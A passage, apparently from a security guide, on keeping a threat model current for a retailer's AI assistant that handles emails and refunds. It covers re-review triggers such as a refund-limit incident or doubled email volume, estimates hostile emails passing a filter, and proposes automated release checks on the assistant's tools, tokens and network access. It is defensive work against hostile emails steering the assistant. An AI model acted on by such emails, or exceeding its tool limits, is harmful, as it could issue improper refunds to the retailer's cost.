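- **An incident or near miss.** If the hourly limit stops the refund service, someone has to find out why, even if no money was lost.
- **A large change in volume.** If the number of emails doubles and one in 10,000 is still hostile, about 37 a year will pass the filter. The approval threshold and hourly limit will need new calculations too.

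People forget to report changes, especially small ones, so the retailer should automate some of the checks. The program that releases new versions can compare the assistant's actual tools, tokens and network connections with those in the threat model, and block the release if they differ. The retailer can also review the threat model every six months to catch slower changes that would not otherwise prompt an update, such as reviewers spending ten seconds on each refund when the threat model is based on them spending a minute.
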